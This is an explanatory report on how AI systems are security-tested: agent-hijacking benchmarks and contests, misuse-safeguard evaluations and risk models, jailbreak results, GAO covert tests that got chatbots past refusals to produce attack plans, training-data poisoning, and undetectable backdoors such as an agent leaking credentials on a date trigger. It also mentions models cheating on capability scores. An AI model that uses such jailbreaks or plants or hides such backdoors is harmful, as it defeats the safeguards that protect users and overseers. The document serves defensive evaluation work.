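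| Competition | Prizes, staff and a platform | A wide range of human ideas, unevenly spread | Low, as people and effort differ each time |

Fixed sets are best for comparing many models under the same conditions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo settings. The researchers made each model always choose its most likely next word, which reduces random variation. If they reran the comparison next year, they could attribute most of any change in the results to the models. But a model can do well on a fixed set and still be vulnerable to a new attack, as CAISI showed in January 2025.

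Testers can use an automated search to find such attacks without paying people to think of them, and can run the same program on every model. The computing cost rises with the number of scenarios, attempts and repeated runs. This may be why CAISI used all 12 combinations for the public attacks but only one for the search, although CAISI doesn't give a reason. A search will also miss any kind of attack that its program can't produce.

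Competitions draw on the widest range of ideas, and they can be cheap. Gray Swan's prize pool works out at less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the cost of staff, the platform and running the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that an earlier, larger Gray Swan contest drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in one month, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

The organisers have less control over where contestants focus. Gray Swan hid the models' names and gave them different labels for each participant to keep people from favouring or avoiding particular companies. Prizes also influence what people try. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which would encourage contestants to shorten attacks that already worked as well as look for new ones.

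*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the Gray Swan competition in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest with prizes for hijacking agents that run on commercial software, which should come closer to testing the products companies use. Because the scenarios and contestants change between rounds, a lower score in a later round doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more secure.

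The methods work best together. A company could run a fixed set of attacks on its office assistant after every update, use an automated search before giving the assistant access to the payroll, and pay people to attack it if a leak would be very damaging. Attacks that people or programs discover can then go into the next fixed set. CAISI says it will use the competition data to improve its security tests.

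Most companies can't run the full collection of attacks themselves, because the organisers have to keep it from real attackers. Dziemian and colleagues gave the full data to UK AISI and CAISI, and gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. They published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but none on a closed model. A company that uses those 95 to test an assistant built on a closed model will probably get an excellent score, and would learn more by asking Gray Swan to run the full collection.

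## Testing whether safeguards against misuse hold

The user is the victim in a hijacking test but the attacker in a safeguard test. For example, the user might ask the office assistant for malicious software instead of draft replies. Testers want to know whether the assistant helps, how useful its help is, and how much work the user has to do to get it.

Misuse tests are harder to score than hijacking tests. Testers who try to hijack the assistant can check whether the payroll file reached the attacker's mailbox. But when someone asks for malicious software, the assistant may refuse, answer vaguely, give half of what the user wanted, or give a full answer that is wrong. Scoring methods treat these outcomes differently, and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

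### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends a five-step process to developers. It draws on AISI's own tests of companies' safeguards and comes with a template of questions for developers to answer.

The developer starts by stating what the safeguards must prevent. Companies usually have a policy that forbids customers from using the model for certain purposes, such as cyber-attacks. AISI suggests turning this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. Testers can check whether the safeguards meet this requirement, but they cannot test the policy itself, because it only sets out what customers are forbidden to do. The requirement should also specify which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

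Next, the developer describes its safeguards, which AISI divides into three groups. System safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep people who seek such help from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two groups working over time, and would include a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks. The process doesn't cover protection against theft of the model.

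The third step is to gather evidence. A developer can run a fixed set of harmful requests, use AI to search for weaknesses, or hire a red team to attack the whole system or one part of it. AISI wants outsiders to collect some of this evidence or to assess it. A developer eager to release a model may otherwise be too easily satisfied.

The developer then plans how it will repeat the tests as new jailbreaks appear. It decides whether the safeguards are good enough only after making this plan, so good test results are not sufficient by themselves. AISI also encourages developers to show their reasoning to outside reviewers and to publish a version without the sensitive details.

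These steps don't specify what result a developer should aim for. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025, addresses this by examining which measurements of safeguards are useful and what thresholds a developer could set for a given level of risk.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

AISI proposes using a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk from novices below a threshold.

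The developer first asks experts to write harmful requests that represent the help a novice would need. Red teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. An answer counts in full only if it is as helpful as the one the assistant would have given without safeguards.

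Account bans would disrupt this test, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have lost one, and adds the time needed to replace it to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes two days and a red teamer would have lost five accounts, the developer adds ten days.

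The result is an amount of effort. To turn it into a risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen anyway. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is their chance of success if they spend time t. The developer calculates R with the assistant and without it, and the difference is the uplift.

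The safeguards enter through p(t). Without them, a novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get r answers. With them, the novice also needs E(r) days to get past the safeguards, which is what the red team measured. The novice ends up with the same answers and so the same chance of success, but later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here "pre" and "post" mean before and after adding safeguards. Because some people give up in the meantime, the delay reduces the expected damage.

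An invented example has 20 attempts at misuse a year. Anyone who gets 100 answers from the assistant has a 10% chance of causing £50 million of damage, and anyone who stops earlier has no chance. Without safeguards, getting 100 answers takes 20 days at five a day. The red team finds that getting past the safeguards 100 times adds 40 days. Doing the same work without the assistant would take 80 days.

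| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last this long | Expected successes per year | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 80 | 1 | 0.1 | £5 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 10 | 1 | £50 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 2 | 0.2 | £10 million |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from £45 million a year to £5 million. If the developer's threshold is £8 million, it can release the assistant.

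But the third column is a guess about how patient criminals are. If four people a year, instead of two, would persist for 60 days, the expected damage with safeguards is £20 million and the uplift is £15 million, so the assistant fails. The red team's result is the same in both cases. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, many of which come from surveys of experts. They say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. Too much caution is also a problem, because developers may start to ignore evaluations that keep raising false alarms.

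Even with poor inputs, the model shows what a developer's decision depends on. An outside reviewer who disagrees with the release can identify the number they dispute, which is hard to do when a company says only that extensive red teaming found its safeguards robust.

The argument also depends on who the red teamers are. Clymer and colleagues require them to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, to have at least the same resources, and to earn large sums if they succeed. They shouldn't own shares in the company, since they would then profit from failing. The developer also shouldn't train the model on their attacks, apart from its routine fixes, because the safeguards might then stop only this red team.

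Testing continues after release, when far more people can look for jailbreaks. In the example, if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their illustrative settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt even with a fully cooperative assistant.

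The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic if news of it spreads widely. A month would also be far too slow for harm that takes only a few days or a handful of answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

### Refusals, known jailbreaks and useful detail

Few published tests estimate risk. Most report simpler measures, and CAISI used several of these to test GLM-5.2. It set up GLM-5.2 as someone running it at home would, and the American models as they are offered to the public.

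| Test | Requests | Measure | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber questions | 30 single requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose | Full compliance and relevant detail | Refused most, with or without a public jailbreak |
| Biology questions | A private selection of sensitive questions | Full compliance and relevant detail | Answered more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models |
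| Exploit development | 10 ExploitBench tasks | Messages completed before a refusal or block, up to 300 | Never refused |

The simplest measure is how often a model refuses harmful requests when nobody tries to trick it. This matters because many people who misuse a model won't use a jailbreak if they don't need one. UK AISI has found that some systems answer certain malicious requests when asked directly, even in areas their safeguards are supposed to cover.

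A refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of requests. CAISI gave all 30 of its cyber requests a clearly malicious purpose because security professionals ask many of the same technical questions as criminals, and a model that refused them all would be useless for defence. The test therefore shows whether GLM-5.2 refuses users who state a malicious purpose, which real criminals can leave out.

The exploit-development tasks don't include any statement of malicious intent or mention a victim, and GLM-5.2 attempted all ten without objecting. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with cyber-attacks when the request isn't openly malicious.

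That counts as a failure only if the safeguards were meant to prevent it, so AISI asks developers to state first what their safeguards are for. A developer might decide that its model should help anyone write exploits, because defenders write them too. Either way, a reader who saw only the results of the 30 cyber questions would think the model much more cautious than it is.

The message count also has a weakness, because it measures when a model stops rather than what it has done by then. A model that refuses after 150 messages looks half as permissive as one that never refuses, but it may already have written a working exploit.

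CAISI tested each model against 30 public jailbreaks and, as with hijacking, reported results for the most effective one. Even that one barely changed how often GLM-5.2 complied with the cyber requests.

Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks can exaggerate how well it works. If every jailbreak worked on 10% of requests and CAISI tried each on 30 requests, the best would typically appear to work on about seven, or 23%, by luck alone. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking test by using a separate set of scenarios to choose attacks, but it mentions no such set for jailbreaks. This error, if it occurred, would have made GLM-5.2 look worse, so it doesn't cast doubt on the model's good result.

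The small number of questions is a bigger limitation, because a model that refused all 30 could still comply with nearly 10% of requests of that kind. CAISI also used only public jailbreaks and ran no automated search like the one it used for hijacking.

Testing with known jailbreaks can still reveal differences between models when one has very weak safeguards. In September 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. GLM-5.2 did much better ten months later, although the two evaluations are not directly comparable.

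Even when a jailbreak gets an answer, the answer may be useless, so CAISI also measured how detailed the answers were. For each question, it had a list of keywords that a useful answer would contain, and it calculated the percentage that appeared. The best public jailbreak tended to lower GLM-5.2's score on the cyber questions, and jailbreaks often lowered its score in biology too. CAISI doesn't explain why, but a model may have trouble answering a question well when it is worded strangely to disguise it.

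A headline compliance rate doesn't show how useful the answers are to an attacker. If a jailbreak raises compliance from 5% to 40% but most of the new answers are vague, the increase greatly overstates what the attacker has gained. However, CAISI's main compliance measure counts only answers that comply fully, so it leaves out partial answers that may be enough for an attacker.

Keywords are a rough guide to usefulness, because an answer can contain all the right terms and get the steps wrong, or give correct help in words that aren't on the list. CAISI says its biology test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. To check accuracy, a subject expert has to read the answers or, where it is safe, try them out. The scoring system in the safety case has a similar gap, because it compares each answer with the same model's answer without safeguards, which may also be wrong.

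### How long an expert needs

UK AISI often uses a different measure, which is how long its staff, posing as attackers, need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets answers to many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the results for biological misuse requests on two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The first took 10 minutes of expert time because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

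That is roughly a fortyfold increase, which UK AISI attributes to better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of jailbreaks. But the second system's safeguards also failed. UK AISI says it found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and that the answers it got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Expert attacks therefore don't seem to make answers vaguer, as the public jailbreaks did with GLM-5.2.

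The uplift model shows why testers look for universal jailbreaks in particular. In the invented case, red teamers needed 40 days because they had to get past the safeguards again for each new request. With a universal jailbreak, they would have to do that work only once. If finding it takes a day and using it takes no extra time, the novice needs 21 days instead of 60, one day more than with no safeguards.

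The seven hours an expert took to find a jailbreak therefore wouldn't add much protection by themselves against an attempt that lasts for weeks. The delay helps more if novices take far longer, as UK AISI expects, or if the developer notices the jailbreak and blocks it. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer updates its model and filters every 24 hours to stop newly discovered attacks, so a jailbreak that took a day to find might last only a day. A tester who measures how long it takes to find an attack should also check how long it keeps working.

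The time it takes to find a jailbreak is also a poor guide to how long later attackers will need. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, others can use it in minutes, so the seven hours needed to find it delay only the first attacker. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teamers to search the internet for jailbreaks and even buy them on black markets, as criminals would.

Results vary widely between systems and subjects. UK AISI found that anyone could jailbreak some recent models with basic methods, while others took specialists many hours. The same model usually took much longer to jailbreak for biology than for other subjects. Some extra filters look for only one kind of misuse, and blocking dangerous biology affects ordinary customers less than blocking, for example, all questions about software flaws. If a company reports that its biology safeguards lasted seven hours,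 that doesn't show how long its hacking safeguards would last.

The time also depends on who is looking and how well they know the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testers who work with a company over a long period find more complex weaknesses than they would in a single evaluation. Anthropic was in daily contact with the two institutes at critical stages. Testers with that much knowledge may need less time than an outsider, so their result may understate how well the safeguards hold against outsiders. They may also find serious flaws that an outsider would miss.

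These figures cover models released up to October 2025, and developers have changed their models and safeguards many times since. Attackers have also improved, and AISI reported in February 2026 that automated attacks had defeated some of the strongest defences.

### GAO's covert tests

The tests described so far require technical skill, and developers help with many of them. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes a test from the position of an ordinary customer. In spring 2026, investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular platforms, to see whether they could get help planning a serious attack.

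GAO consulted experts to choose two scenarios, one involving mass casualties and the other an attack on the electrical grid. It randomly assigned two platforms to each. All four platforms produced plans that GAO judged feasible, and each took less than 12 hours. GAO's investigators checked the information through their own research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised on which parts the investigators could safely verify.

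In every case, the platform responded to GAO's requests by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, so all four platforms would have passed a test that stopped at the first refusal. The investigators got around these measures with common techniques.

GAO's method has an advantage over most red teaming because it tests every safeguard between a customer and a harmful answer. Clymer and colleagues had to measure the effect of account bans separately and add it to the total. GAO's investigators were subject to real suspensions, so the agency's 12-hour figure already includes any delay the suspensions caused.

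The results are less useful for comparing companies. GAO tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and identifies the results only by letter. Even if the platforms were named, readers couldn't fairly rank the four, because two had a different task from the other two. One success per platform shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

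GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms combined it into workable plans within hours, instead of the weeks or months this would otherwise take. The best way to measure how much AI adds, known as uplift, is to give the same task to two groups, one with AI and one without. In a comparison like this in biology, UK AISI found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet.

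An attacker with a plan also has to obtain materials, avoid detection and carry it out. Under the uplift model, faster planning raises the risk most if the difficulty of planning would otherwise make people give up. GAO's test can't show whether it would, but it does weaken the argument that a model is harmless because its answers are already online. Finding scattered facts and judging which ones fit together takes time and skill, and a chatbot can save the user much of both.

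The four developers told GAO that they continually test their systems and use several layers of protection. According to ABC News, all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them. The results were about seven months old when GAO released the report on 18 November. The developers may have fixed some of the weaknesses since the tests, but only another covert test could confirm this from a customer's side.

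The findings have still led to plans for Senate hearings on AI risks. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation, plans to hold them when she becomes chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January.

### Why prompts understate the risk of open-weight models

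GAO's investigators could only type requests and read the answers, because the companies kept the weights on their own servers. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can also cheaply remove its refusals and, as UK AISI points out, turn off any separate filter that comes with it.

CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because anyone with the weights can do everything CAISI's testers did and more, such as altering the model. Even a very good score on a prompt-based test leaves the risk from altered copies unknown. For example, if an open-weight model complied with 5% of harmful requests in such a test, an altered copy might comply with nearly all of them.

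CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, so its results don't show how much an altered copy would reveal when asked the sensitive biology questions that the original refused. Testing an altered copy would be more informative for estimating misuse than another round of jailbreaks. In the uplift model, removing the refusals reduces the time needed to evade the safeguards to the time needed to alter one copy or find one that somebody else has altered.

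The prompt-based results still matter to a company that runs GLM-5.2 as a service, because its customers can send prompts but can't access the weights, much like customers of a closed model. The company can also add filters, ban accounts and block new jailbreaks, but it would have to test its own version to find out how much these measures help.

Closed models can have a milder form of the same problem. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or offer versions with fewer filters. UK AISI warns that such access may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. Testing only the public chatbot wouldn't reveal them, so an evaluator should check what kinds of access the developer sells.

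Developers of open-weight models may have more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. UK AISI mentions early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can stop a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, though it isn't clear how precise or effective this is in practice.

Weak protection of open-weight models also limits what strong safeguards on closed models can achieve. UK AISI argues that these safeguards give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It estimates in its report that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If an ability first appears in a well-defended closed model, the safeguards may therefore delay widespread misuse by less than a year, and by even less if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker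 safeguards.

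## Testing the training data, the software and the infrastructure around a model

A model can refuse every harmful request and ignore every planted instruction in a test and still be insecure. An attacker may have poisoned its training data, or its developer may have built it on a downloaded model that already had a backdoor. A thief may copy the weights from the developer's servers, or a bug in the software that connects the model to a company's email may let an attacker in.

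Testers need different methods for each of these weaknesses. They can examine software and servers much as they would at any other company, but nobody has a reliable way to check a large model for a hidden backdoor.

### How little poisoned data it takes

Developers train language models on so much public web text that almost anyone can write something that ends up in the training data, according to UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models harder to poison than small ones, because large models train on more text.

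In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The table shows the main results, with text measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

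| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share of text in 250 poisoned documents | Did 100 documents work? | Did 250 documents work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | No | Yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | No | Yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | No | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | No | Yes |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 documents were enough to poison either one. If an attacker had needed to supply 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

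The gibberish backdoor is more of a nuisance than a danger. Anthropic says the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without training the model any further, which isn't true of many harmful backdoors. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make an office assistant send out a payroll file. Souly and colleagues also didn't give these models the safety training that developers normally add before release, which might remove the backdoor. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Anthropic also says the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters.

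Souly and colleagues also tested a harmful backdoor at a later stage of training, by fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so it could have done well in an ordinary safeguard test.

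Anthropic argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting text into the training data. That may be easier than it sounds. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

Checking the data by hand is also nearly hopeless. The 13-billion-parameter model's training data would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. An automatic filter can scan everything, but its designers have to know what to look for, and gibberish is probably easier to spot than most poisoned text.

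### When clean data makes the poison stronger

A tester might check a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it and seeing whether the model misbehaves. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that this check can make a harmful dataset look safe.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 poisoned examples associated with answering in German. The model never answered in German afterwards. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained a trigger, and never otherwise. The longer training doesn't explain the change, because the same amount of training on the poisoned examples alone still produced no German.

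Clarke and colleagues found a smaller effect, but on more worrying behaviour. Training on clean data raised the share of misaligned answers, such as ones that express harmful aims, from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present. Given a normal prompt, the model behaved much as it had before training.

They attribute this to the contrast that the clean examples provide. If every example contains the trigger, the model is unlikely to learn that the trigger matters. If it is also trained on similar examples with neither the trigger nor the unwanted behaviour, it can learn to connect the two.

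Other studies have found that clean data weakens a poison or makes little difference, so testers can't assume that clean data will have a particular effect. Clarke and colleagues used small models and didn't test the main stage of training, in which a language model learns from web text. Still, their results are a good reason to test the full mixture of data a developer plans to use, not just each dataset separately.

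### Why no published test can show that a model has no backdoor

Many companies never see the training data because they download a finished model. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside datasets and models it relies on. Their report covers TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in AI models, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. NIST and other bodies tested the detection methods.

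A backdoor in an agent can be very hard to notice. *SilentCall* (2026) altered an open-weight agent so that it secretly sends out login credentials when the date falls in a certain year. The user gets the same answer whether or not this happens. A tester who read only the answers would miss the backdoor, and so would one who read the full record of the agent's actions but ran the test with the date set to a different year.

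Testers can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than 30 years. The trigger may also be something other than a phrase, such as the date in this case.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find a backdoor without guessing its trigger. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the unwanted behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's tests, but it needs a lot of computing power. Reese and colleagues say today's large language models have so many possible inputs that traditional detection methods are obsolete.

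Detectors can also find weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, an image model may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows show them in fields. Finding such a weakness doesn't prove sabotage, but attackers may be able to exploit an accidental association much as they would a planted trigger.

Newer tools have had some success with models of moderate size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

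A clean result from such a scanner is useful evidence. If a buyer thinks that one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor, a clean result from a scanner that misses 5 in 41 would reduce that estimate to about one in 800. But this holds only if the backdoor is like those in the test, and an attacker who knows about the scanner can plant a different kind. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, built another scanning system and concludes that it supports "forensic triage" (picking out models that need a closer look), but doesn't claim that it can clear a model for use.

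There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a general test is possible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible test will detect, if some standard assumptions in cryptography are true. One proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. To find the backdoor by querying the model, a tester would in effect have to forge a signature. For certain simple models, the paper also proves that even a tester with the weights and the training data can't tell whether there is a backdoor.

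The proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so they don't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning the data probably can be detected in some cases. But if the proofs' assumptions are true, no test can certify every model as clean. If CAISI reports that it found no backdoor in a foreign model, the model could still contain one that its methods missed.

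Removing a backdoor is difficult too. According to Reese and colleagues, existing methods can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that the model is clean. A company can still limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions, as it can with hijacking.

### What CAISI and AISI found in commercial products

Flaws in the software around a model are easier to find and fix. In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, but published only short accounts of the work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) states that CAISI helped identify security issues, and refers readers to the companies for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* adds that both companies provided non-public tools and information about their safeguards. The specific findings come from the companies,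 which had an interest in presenting the work as a success.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and visit websites on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities in the software. At first, CAISI thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them, but it then got past those protections by combining the software flaws with agent hijacking.

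The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The company doesn't say how many attempts the 50% figure is based on or whether CAISI tested the fix.

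Separate tests of the software and the model might well have missed this. A software tester could have found the same two flaws and dismissed them as harmless. A hijacking test in a simulated office might have shown that the model sometimes follows planted instructions, but it wouldn't have included the flaws in the real product. CAISI's team had experts in both cybersecurity and agent hijacking, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities.

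AISI was testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, but some of the faults it found were in how OpenAI had configured the product. Harmful material could enter or leave it without triggering moderation, so even a perfect filter wouldn't have caught it. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met roughly every week, and AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers.

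CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to guard its Claude models. The testers could start with an unprotected model and then adapt their attacks to increasingly strong defences. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, because blocking only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

CAISI has since made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk. But this access remains voluntary. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

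### Breaking into the developer

An attacker who breaks into the developer's network may not need to fool the model or find a flaw in the product. Companies check their defences with penetration tests, in which they hire experts to try to break in under agreed rules. An AI developer's test could cover staff accounts, cloud settings, and the systems that train the model, store its weights and run it for customers. Gekker and colleagues want testers to examine who can access the training data and saved copies of unfinished models, and whether an attacker could misuse the company's internal AI tools.

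A penetration test checks a developer's network rather than its model's behaviour, so a developer could pass one and still sell an assistant that strangers can hijack by email. Doing well on hijacking tests doesn't show that the model's weights are safe either.

Model weights are an attractive target because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief can use the model without paying to train it. Outsiders know little about how well developers protect their weights. Gekker and colleagues say that companies can't reliably assess the security of a developer whose model they deploy, and that auditors have no agreed procedures for doing so.

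More is public about the technology developers could use. Confidential computing isolates the weights in a protected part of the hardware while the model runs. Gekker and colleagues think this offers some security, but not enough against the most capable attackers, because it depends on dozens of components and a flaw in any one could expose the weights.

They propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the model inside it. Users could send requests and receive answers, but nobody could copy the weights. A finished version is probably several years away, and it wouldn't stop an attacker from collecting the model's answers and using them to train another model to imitate it.

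### What government red teams could add

Gekker and colleagues rate attackers by capability in an agenda published in July 2026. Commercial red teams can generally imitate persistent criminal groups and other non-state attackers (OC3), as well as some leading hacking organisations (OC4). No commercial service can fully imitate a state with large resources (OC5). A government red team could come closer because it could use intelligence about how foreign states attack.

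Some of the authors work for a company that sells red teaming, but the argument doesn't depend on their word alone. A private company normally has no access to classified intelligence, and a test based on guesses about a foreign state's methods could easily miss the methods that state uses.

Governments have no agreed way to do red teaming. Gekker and colleagues call for rules on what the team may attack, how it should handle sensitive findings and how to make sure the developer fixes the problems. There are also no standards for the team's skills, time and budget. Without them, a developer could hire a small team, forbid its most effective methods and present the result as evidence of strong security.

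Even a government team would have much less time than a hostile state, which might spend years getting a spy hired. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest giving the testers a head start, such as an insider's login or physical access to a building. This is a sensible way to find out what a spy could do, but a team that reaches the weights with an employee's login hasn't shown that an outsider could reach them.

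The agenda also suggests deadlines for repairs, for example two weeks for urgent problems and four for other serious ones, followed by a new test. OpenAI made its repairs to ChatGPT Agent much faster than that, but changing how a developer stores its weights may take longer than patching a product.

Continuous testing might work better than occasional exercises. Gekker and colleagues point to the US nuclear regulator, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. AI developers might resist a similar arrangement, since the inspectors would learn a great deal about how to steal the developers' most valuable asset.

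## Judging whether the numbers can be trusted

A company choosing a model for its office assistant might read in one report that testers hijacked model A in 2% of attempts, and in another that testers hijacked model B in 6%. Model A may well be safer, but the gap could also come from a weaker attacker, luck in a small test, or a grader that missed some successes. Capability scores can mislead in similar ways, and models sometimes raise them by cheating.

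### What an attack success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that "attack success rate" in jailbreak research usually means a share of goals, although the term suggests a share of attacks. Testers begin with a list of harmful requests, called goals, and may try many times to get each one answered. They must then decide whether one harmful answer in fifty tries counts as a success, and the rate depends heavily on that decision.

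Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft treat a published rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attacker achieves a certain kind of goal. This probability can't be observed directly, and to define it, testers have to specify the goals, what counts as achieving one, the attacker's knowledge and resources, and how they combine several attempts into a single result. Two rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same probability. Similarly, comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would be unfair no matter how many patients were studied.

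One of the paper's examples of such a comparison comes from a 2023 study of a Llama 2 model. The study reported that a new jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 answers to each request, had another model pick the most promising one, and graded that. For the established method, they graded one answer per request. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

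A real attacker can ask 392 times, so 89% may be a fair measure of what someone that persistent could achieve. It doesn't show that the new method is better, because the old one might also have done well with 392 tries.

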